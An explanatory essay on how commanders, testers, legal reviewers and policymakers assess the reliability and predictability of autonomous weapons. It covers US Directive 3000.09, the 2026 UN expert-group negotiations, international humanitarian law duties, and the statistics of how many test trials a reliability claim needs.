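# How military and political leaders judge the reliability and predictability of autonomous weapons before using force

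## Autonomous weapons and who decides to use them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People build it, test it, check that its use can be lawful, approve it and switch it on, but none of them picks the specific target it strikes. They therefore make most of their judgements about force before the attack, based on what they believe the weapon will do.

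Autonomous weapons already existed in 2017, when a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts 49 of these that could select and attack targets on their own. Most such systems protected ships, bases or territory against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Almost all had a person watching who could step in, and they attacked objects, not people. States have spent years negotiating over a definition of autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. The ICRC points out that even a weapon with a very simple design can be highly autonomous in its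 targeting.

The anti-radar loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, is a long-standing example of an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy is the best-known model. Before launch, it is loaded with a description of the radio signal that a certain kind of radar emits. It then circles over an area. When it detects a matching signal, it flies towards the source and explodes. An engineer wrote the rule for what counts as a target, and anyone with access to the software can read it.

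A weapon that recognises targets by machine learning has no written rule for what counts as a target. Engineers show a neural network many labelled images until it can distinguish, say, armoured vehicles from lorries and tractors, and the weapon attacks whatever the network classifies as an armoured vehicle. The network's criterion is spread across a large number of numerical settings that no one can read as a description of an armoured vehicle. A wrong label may be harmless in a tool that only advises an analyst, because the analyst can look again. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers the same kind of network in a weapon that attacks on its own, and concludes that it could lead to mistaken attacks that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

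### What activation leaves open

With a remotely controlled weapon, the user chooses the target, time and place, even if the missile takes a while to arrive. With an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC explains, the user sets a general target profile, and the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches. A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition knows the search area, the flight time and the type of signal, but not which radar it will find, when it will find it, or what will be nearby. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as greater distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to use force and its consequences.

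The decision to activate an autonomous weapon therefore depends on predicting what it will encounter and how it will respond. Test results help a commander predict the response. Intelligence about the area helps her predict what the weapon will encounter, but it becomes outdated while the munition is in the air. She can be right about how the weapon will behave and still hit a radar beside an occupied school because she was wrong about what was in the area.

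Users can make an autonomous weapon's effects easier to predict. Boulanin and colleagues group the measures into limits on the weapon itself (target types, area, duration), control of the surroundings (keeping civilians out, or choosing places where there are none) and human supervision during the operation. The effects of a weapon operating for twenty minutes over open sea are far easier to predict than those of one operating for six hours over a coastal town. Supervision is the weakest of the three for this purpose, because it works only if the supervisor understands the situation, has time to act and has a working link to the weapon. The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

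### From developer to operator

The person who activates an autonomous weapon is the last of many decision-makers, the people whose approval puts it to use. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, mapped the process for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Political leaders decide that a military intervention is necessary. Strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns the objectives into tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons. UNIDIR's infographic shows this process as an iceberg, with the deployment of the weapon as the visible tip. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, include technology developers and advisers in the human element of the use of force. Knowledge of the weapon has to pass between all these people,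 and some of it is lost in the process.

Developers know best how an autonomous weapon works. They know what data went into training, which design assumptions they made and what went wrong in early versions, but even their knowledge has gaps. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them meant to identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and several of the ten were at an early stage, so it cannot show how common such gaps are, but it does show that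 they exist even among developers. Developers hand on a product and a specification, but their informal knowledge, such as knowing that there were too few training images taken in fog, tends to stay with the team.

Testers know how the system performed, how often, and under which operating conditions (terrain, weather, targets, adversary behaviour and communications). They may not know why it failed when it did. They pass on their findings as a score, and the conditions behind it are easily lost. This matters because autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing, as Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* (2021). One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

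The legal reviewer asks whether a state could use the new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to carry out this review. Lawyers know the rules of war but generally learn about the weapon from a file that others give them, so a thin file leaves them little basis for an opinion. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons let senior officials request a waiver of the testing requirements, but not of the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A lawyer could then have had to answer the full legal question with only part of the evidence. The next official in the process receives mainly a conclusion with conditions, and any doubts that were recorded are in the annexes.

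The approving official sees summaries of all this and weighs them against military need. For example, a US memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems requires approvers to use documentation from any other service or agency that has already cleared a component, use case or test result, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They must also grant interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, and legal reviews of such weapons should take ten days from receipt of the necessary information. The Department of War's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also rules out a second safety review of a system in the same set-up and use unless a significant change has introduced a new risk.

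*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued the counter-drone memorandum in November. Many counter-drone systems are not autonomous weapons, and the memorandum does not change the rules on their operational use. Its approach is still of wider interest because it lets one service rely on another's test results when approving a system. When the threat and surroundings match, this avoids repeating tests while people are under attack. But if the first base is in a desert and the second is beside an airport, the results cover the wrong conditions, and someone has to notice the difference. The memorandum also requires an official who refuses a request to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, which gives an official with doubts another reason to approve the request.

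Commanders know the mission, the enemy and the ground, so they are the first people in the chain of decisions who can compare test conditions with those of the attack, but they are often the furthest from the tests. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats knowledge of the weapon's functions and effects, combined with awareness of the situation, as the first basis of control. It counts ignorance of the system as a way control fails, whether through poor training, an incomplete grasp of how the system works or a wrong idea of its capabilities. The problem is worse when a target appears too late for deliberate planning, because the same checks have to fit into a much shorter period.

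Operators receive the commander's intention as an order and a group of settings, and they may not know which assumptions about the area the settings are based on. But they watch the system daily and notice patterns in its behaviour that no document records. This knowledge should get back to the developers, so it is a concern beyond the first deployment that the three officials could not say whether anyone would monitor their systems.

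The United States may change how weapons pass from testers to commanders. Hegseth's Project Agincourt is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. However, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo issued two months after Hegseth proposed the command set near-term deadlines for it. Current plans put one joint task force in charge of operational testing, training and deployment. That would shorten the path from tester to commander, but it would also put the people who test the weapon in the same organisation as those who want to field it. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

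An April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official, however, said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That could be true even though some air defences have automatic modes, since the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons mostly ran on simple rule-based software, which many people would not call AI. If the doctrine becomes practice, more of the judgement will shift to the people who test and approve the systems.

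### Reliability, predictability and understandability

People involved in decisions about autonomous weapons often use one word for several properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, finds that the term "transparency" is used to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. Three of these need separate definitions for a decision about force. Reliability is the probability that a system performs as intended under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses, and testers estimate it from repeated trials. Predictability is how well a person can anticipate what the system will do in a particular use and what effects it will have. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why the system behaves as it does.

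A weapon can be highly reliable and still have unpredictable effects. In the ICRC's account, an anti-personnel mine may detonate every time something of a certain weight presses on it. The mine is then highly reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense that everyone knows the process. It is still highly unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns outcomes, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The same is true of radar-hunting munitions. Both weapons are easy to understand, but fully understanding how they work does not by itself tell a commander what will happen.

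A weapon's average success rate can hide the conditions in which it fails, so its predictability depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the machine. Suppose two munitions each strike the right kind of object in 95 of 100 trials. The first fails at random, while the second fails whenever there is snow on the ground, as there was in five of its trials. A commander who knows about the snow can forecast the second munition much better than the first, but one who has only the score may use it in snow and see it fail every time.

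An operator can also predict a system's behaviour without understanding its inner workings. After months of working with an image-recognition system, she may know that it mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks but have no idea why. This is functional understanding: she knows what the system can do, where it fails and what its effects will be. It may be enough while conditions stay the same, but when they change, she has little basis for judging whether the change will affect the system's performance.

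*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, is the fullest attempt to sort out these terms. It holds that AI should do what people expect of it (predictability) and for reasons they can understand (understandability). It then separates technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs a task in use compared with its performance in testing or on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a given mission. An autonomous system can have high technical predictability and low operational predictability without malfunctioning, because people send it into situations that they cannot fully describe beforehand.

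This resembles the ICRC's division into narrow and broad predictability, but the two are not quite the same. The ICRC's narrow sense is about knowing how the system works, which is close to understandability, while Holland Michel's technical sense is about consistent performance, which is close to reliability. A neural network with an excellent and stable test record would be predictable in the technical sense but could still be unpredictable in the ICRC's narrow sense. An official who reads that a weapon is "predictable" should want to know which sense the writer meant.

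Spazian and colleagues, who summarise the 2020 study, add that predictability and understandability both vary with the surroundings and with a person's capacity to understand the system, so no single measurement holds for all users. A developer may find a weapon predictable when a commander does not. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, it was still unclear when the study came out how much of either property is enough and how to measure it.

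### Calibrated trust

Decision-makers need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its actual performance in the conditions at hand warrants. *Trust or Bust* (2024) describes this as trusting neither too much nor too little, and notes that AI systems can be brittle, struggling with tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for.

Trusting too much includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should raise doubt. The commander in January also trusts too much, not by ignoring information but by applying a score in conditions where it does not hold. Trusting too little can also harm people. A crew that keeps a sound air defence system in manual mode during a missile salvo may fire too slowly and lose the ship.

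How attainable calibration seems depends on how one thinks these weapons fail. In a statement that UNIDIR released with his 2021 report, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that such weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours and that the gaps in knowledge come from how people develop, test, update and limit them.

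"Unforeseeable" seems too strong for the radar-hunting munition. Anyone can foresee the kind of error it might make, such as homing on a radar with civilians close by, but not when it will happen. The word fits a learned image classifier in varied terrain much better, because even the kind of error may be a surprise. The more hopeful view depends on whether the narrow range stays narrow and the commander knows where it ends.

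## What law and policy expect decision-makers to know

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits what a commander may attack and how much harm she may do to civilians. No article of IHL requires her to understand her weapon, but she cannot stay within those limits without some idea of what it will do. National policies and a text negotiated at the United Nations try to specify how well she must understand the weapon and who must ensure that she does.

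### Duties that depend on foreseeing effects

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. A commander who launches a radar-hunting munition therefore needs to know whether any civilian radar in the search area emits a signal similar enough to match the one loaded into the weapon.

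Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and an autonomous weapon makes the harm harder to forecast because it depends on which target the weapon finds. Suppose the munition could find any of four radars, three in open country and one beside a clinic. The average expected harm across the four might look acceptable even if attacking the radar beside the clinic would be disproportionate. It is safer to assess each radar separately and keep the munition away from any where an attack would be disproportionate.

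The duty to take precautions comes closest to requiring decision-makers to inform themselves before an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means of attack that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the rules. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. With an autonomous weapon, the commander must do most of the verification before launch, and she verifies a type of target and an area. She also cannot choose the less harmful of two weapons unless she knows how their effects differ.

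In a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued from these rules that the duties of precaution and proportionality presume an attacker can foresee the effects of an attack, even though predictability is not a separate legal requirement. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition.

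Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, so one whose forecast turns out wrong has not necessarily broken the law. Britain recorded that understanding when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998. The classic case dates from 1948, when an American military tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over the destruction of Finnmark, in northern Norway. He had expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. They did not, but the tribunal judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him.

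The word "reasonably" keeps this standard from excusing ignorance. A commander who never opens a file warning that the weapon fails in snow can hardly plead that she did not know. But if an earlier office left the warning out of the file, and nothing else should have made her suspicious, she may act lawfully even if the weapon she launches hits the wrong target. The standard is fair to her, but it also means there may be no fault under the law on attacks in the decision to launch when the real failure happened earlier. This makes the checks before fielding especially important.

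The main check in treaty law is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The word "all" covers weapons that are unlawful by nature, but "some" matters more for autonomous weapons. The reviewer has to work out in advance where the weapon would go wrong, including in situations that a soldier with a rifle would assess on the spot.

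The article prescribes no method or standard of testing, and states need not publish the results. Compliance is also uneven. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the expert group that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none. He thought reviews were especially important for new technologies whose capabilities are "not entirely understandable", though these are also the technologies reviewers have the least information about.

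Software makes legal reviews hard to time. An engineer can retrain a target-recognition network after lawyers have approved it, and the weapon may then attack different things while looking the same. States in the expert group broadly wanted a new review after important changes but disagreed about how to describe them. Britain and Mozambique preferred "material" to "substantial", and Britain explained that legal reviewers already know the term "material". Whichever word states choose, someone has to decide whether an update crosses the threshold, which may require new tests.

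### The American directive

The most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists described the original's purpose as minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on unintended targets. The 2012 version listed causes of failure including human error, software coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks. Several of these do not depend on how well the weapon was built, so a decision-maker who knows only how well the hardware works is missing part of the risk the directive describes.

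The directive's central requirement is that designers make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That claim goes further than the text, which allows weapons that need no human intervention after activation. Commanders and operators can therefore exercise the required judgement before launch.

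Most of the rest of the directive sets requirements that help inform that judgement. Systems must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, to show that they function as anticipated. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input. The services must train operators and set out procedures for them, and the controls must be readily understandable to a trained operator. Together, these requirements call for commanders to have a functional understanding of the weapons, but whether that is enough is disputed.

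Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, before development begins and again before fielding, according to Breaking Defense. Each review involves two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 version of the policy added a flowchart of the decisions officials have to work through and a working group to support them. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. Most of the autonomous weapons that SIPRI found in service in 2017 were roughly of that kind, so the reviews mainly apply to newer and more ambitious weapons.

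Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply these standards. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, were or would be subject to the review process. There are good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing the evidence the reviewers had with what the weapon later did. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but still judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

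In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing that the department's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He cited more capable technology, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran, and said he expected the policy to change more often. At the same hearing Senator Joni Ernst pointed out that the administration wanted to raise the budget of the Pentagon's working group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion. She said the directive was not designed for the pace at which the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions.

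On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 version is the latest known to be public, though it may have been replaced.

The argument over the update is partly about testing. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego warned against any revision that shortened the time for testing and evaluation. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. His confidence is reasonable where a failure would endanger the unit that fires the weapon, but less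 so where it would harm people the unit never sees.

Congress may settle some of this by statute. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the existing review process into law, Liang reports. It would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop these systems, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The records and repository could considerably improve later decisions, because commanders would learn from other units' problems as well as test scores. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and as of the summer neither version had become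 law.

### Targeting doctrine and British policy

The directive governs which autonomous weapons reach the force, while joint targeting doctrine governs how commanders choose what to attack. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV, the revision discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions, and states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This statement is a forecast in a chapter on the future of targeting and does not authorise any particular weapon.

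The same publication warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to bring automation into targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but NDTV reports that it does not supply them. It also does not specify how far a commander can rely on an autonomous weapon.

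British policy puts more weight on understanding. The current version of Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, dates from November 2024. It uses a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The directive is part of a wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". That policy's ethical principles for military AI include understanding and reliability. The people concerned must have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to gain it.

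The American directive achieves a similar result through training and clear controls, so the two countries differ less than their wording suggests. Both policies let the people who apply them decide what "appropriate" means. This flexibility is sensible because the knowledge needed varies with the weapon and its surroundings, but it also means that an official who refuses approval will find it hard to cite a specific standard the weapon fails to meet.

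### The text of the UN expert group

States have tried to agree on common wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) would prohibit the use of such a weapon where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent that IHL requires in the situation at hand. The ban therefore depends on the particular attack, so the same munition could be lawful over an empty sea and unlawful over a port. The word "limited" adds a separate requirement, since a commander may anticipate that a weapon will spread harm she cannot contain.

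Other parts of the draft describe how states should get to that point. Those responsible for using a weapon should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it may carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. This provision helps ensure that what was learned beforehand still applies, because a weapon that changes its own task during an operation is no longer the weapon that was tested.

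The draft also asks states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects in different circumstances. States would do this through testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, and through guidance and training for operators and the chain of command. They should also take measures against automation bias. Because most of these provisions are worded as "should", Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked in March for changes to the section on testing and reviews, as part of the campaign group's case for a legally binding instrument.

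The December draft did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". The July 2026 draft did, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. The July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". By the last week of talks, in early September, the chair's suggested wording no longer included "adequately" or called for "realistic" simulations, and delegations argued over both changes.

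Mexico wanted the word "realistic" restored because tests should reflect how unpredictable combat is. Australia agreed, saying that realistic simulations give users confidence in the system and inform their judgement. Britain asked whether simulations were always necessary, and proposed requiring them only when other means could not establish how the weapon would perform. Utrecht University's speaker objected to the loss of another word, "variable", because without it a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of environments unlike those where it would be used. Utrecht's point seems the most important, since even a very realistic simulation of a desert is of little help to a commander in a city.

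The dispute over "sufficiently" and "adequately" was about how much predictability is enough. The United Arab Emirates had raised that question, and Singapore cited it in supporting a qualifier, which Australia, Britain and Japan also supported. In Australia's version, a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects within IHL. An unqualified "predictable" could mean perfect foresight, which no weapon offers, or almost nothing. The qualifier rules out perfect foresight as the standard but leaves each state to decide how much predictability is enough.

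States also disagreed about the terms "explainability" and "traceability". Britain said that neither has a distinct legal meaning, and that engineers call a system "traceable" when its data and decision logic can be reconstructed, not when the person responsible can be found. It wanted the text to require explanations for those who make decisions about developing and using the system. Spain and Panama wanted to keep the chair's wording, and Spain called the terms cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Utrecht University suggested dropping the terms if necessary and spreading their substance through the rest of the text. It argued that the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate already amounts to requiring predictability, and that states could provide traceability by keeping operational logs.

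The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised it a week later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial machine transcript. The agreed elements include control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. The report therefore keeps the idea of understanding, but it is unclear from his summary what happened to the four contested words. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs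 had been removed.

The chair also put on record how the group understood its definition, which depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting shortly before adoption, a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets, and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A commander who has picked out a column of tanks on a certain road knows which objects to assess, while one who has specified only "tanks" has to consider every tank the weapon might encounter.

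Türkiye joined the consensus at the same meeting only conditionally. It held that the text creates no new legal obligations, that "must" binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go, and that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. On this reading, the disputed wording would be a common reference with legal force only where it repeats existing law.

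The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. More than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), but the conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and make recommendations on its legal nature, Anews reports, so the work runs to 2028 and may or may not end in a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

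### Whether existing law is enough

Russia opposed new rules at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions. He added that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. Türkiye also opposes a treaty and prefers a framework that records where states agree.

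A fuller argument starts from the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". If IHL already requires this, the ban places no new restriction on commanders. Existing law also has the advantage of regulating the attack rather than the technology. A munition with a mediocre classifier may be acceptable over open water, where it can find only warships, while one with an excellent classifier may be unacceptable in a market town. A fixed threshold of predictability would have to be low enough to allow the munition at sea, and might then allow the one in the town too. Strict rules could also lead to more deaths if they prevented the use of an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a tired gunner.

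Supporters of this view can add that armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that behave as expected. Ukraine's delegate told the expert group that any responsible user must be interested in reliability and predictability, and called the provision common sense. But he made this point to argue for keeping the words in the text. A requirement that responsible armies already meet places little extra burden on them, and it sets a standard to which other armies can be held.

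The ICRC agrees with much of this. Its working paper describes the provisions on anticipated effects and predictability as reflecting and implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Both sides therefore accept that an attack with effects nobody can foresee is unlawful. They disagree about whether states need specific rules for testers and developers, whose work takes place long before any attack. The ICRC has the better argument, because the rules on attack bind the commander, who has to work with whatever information testing and review have given her. Article 36 applies earlier, but it does not specify how much testing is required, and it binds only the protocol's parties, which do not include the United States or Türkiye.

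The ICRC acknowledges that its other proposals go beyond existing law. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations, since the weapon might strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that these weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

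The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only those objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying troops can be a lawful target but return to civilian use before the weapon reaches it. A tank is much less likely to lose its military status. The restriction would mean that commanders don't have to predict such changes, which they are badly placed to do, although they would still have to consider whether civilians might be near the target.

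A drawback of both rules is that they would also prohibit some attacks that a commander could predict well, such as one on infantry crossing a stretch of desert that she has good reason to believe is empty of civilians. Defenders of existing law would leave that decision to her, but the ICRC would not, because an enemy soldier in the desert can still surrender after she has launched the weapon.

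## What test results can and cannot establish

When states argued over whether simulations had to be "realistic", they were partly arguing about how much a commander can learn from tests. That depends partly on the number of trials. Reliability is a probability, and a simple formula gives the number of trials needed to show that it is high. It also depends on how closely the trials resemble the attack.

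### How many trials it takes

If a munition succeeds with probability R in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all n trials is Rⁿ. A munition that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence that a munition is more than 90% reliable.

Testers therefore choose n so that a munition with reliability R or lower would rarely get through by luck. If they want confidence C, the chance of a lucky clean run must be at most 1 − C:

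Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Showing 95% reliability at 95% confidence takes −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4 trials, so the munition must complete 59 without a failure. The table gives other cases.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials at 70% confidence | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
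|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 24 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 120 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,204 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need a number of failure-free trials close to three divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials.

After n trials without a failure, the minimum reliability demonstrated at confidence C is (1 − C) to the power 1/n. Ten successes in ten trials therefore show only that a weapon is at least about 74% reliable, at 95% confidence. The weapon may be much more reliable than that, but showing it would take more trials.

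"95% confidence" means that a weapon below the stated reliability would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It is not the chance that the next attack will succeed. Nor is it the probability that the weapon meets the standard, which also depends on what evaluators had reason to believe before the test.

*Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) applied the formula to explosive devices for spacecraft. Like a loitering munition, such a device works only once, so each test uses one up. Benedict showed that five firings without a failure could be reported as 99% reliability with 5% confidence or as 50% reliability with 97% confidence. Both statements are correct, so a reliability figure means little without its confidence level. He calculated that showing 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence would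 take about 1,200 firings for each type of destructive test, which he thought would often be prohibitively expensive.

A small test that allows no failures can also reject good weapons. A weapon that is 99% reliable has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. Testers can allow one failure if they raise the number of trials to 93, but they have to decide this before testing starts. In ASTM's *E3291-21* (2021), a standards body's guide to demonstrating reliability, the test plan sets the number of items, the test time and the maximum number of failures. If testers stop when the record looks good, or find a reason not to count a failure, the stated confidence no longer holds. And if engineers repair a fault found in trial 40, the first 39 successes came from a different version of the weapon.

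These figures all assume independent trials under the conditions of use. Sixty launches at one range, ten a day for six days, share the same ground and much of the same weather and light. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With a correlation of 0.5, the sixty launches are equivalent to about eleven independent ones. Eleven independent trials without a failure show reliability of at least about 76% at 95% confidence, while sixty would show at least 95%.

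### Averages and rare targets

An overall success rate depends on the mix of trials as well as on the weapon. A system might be right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in snow. If testers run 80% of the trials in clear weather and 20% in snow, it scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If they run only 5% of the trials in snow, the same system scores about 93%. In both cases, a commander who uses it in snow can expect it to be right only 60% of the time.

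Breaking the score down by condition helps, but each figure then rests on fewer trials. In a programme of 100 trials, the 60% score in snow would come from 12 successes in 20. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 36% to 81%, so the commander would know that snow is a problem but not how serious it is.

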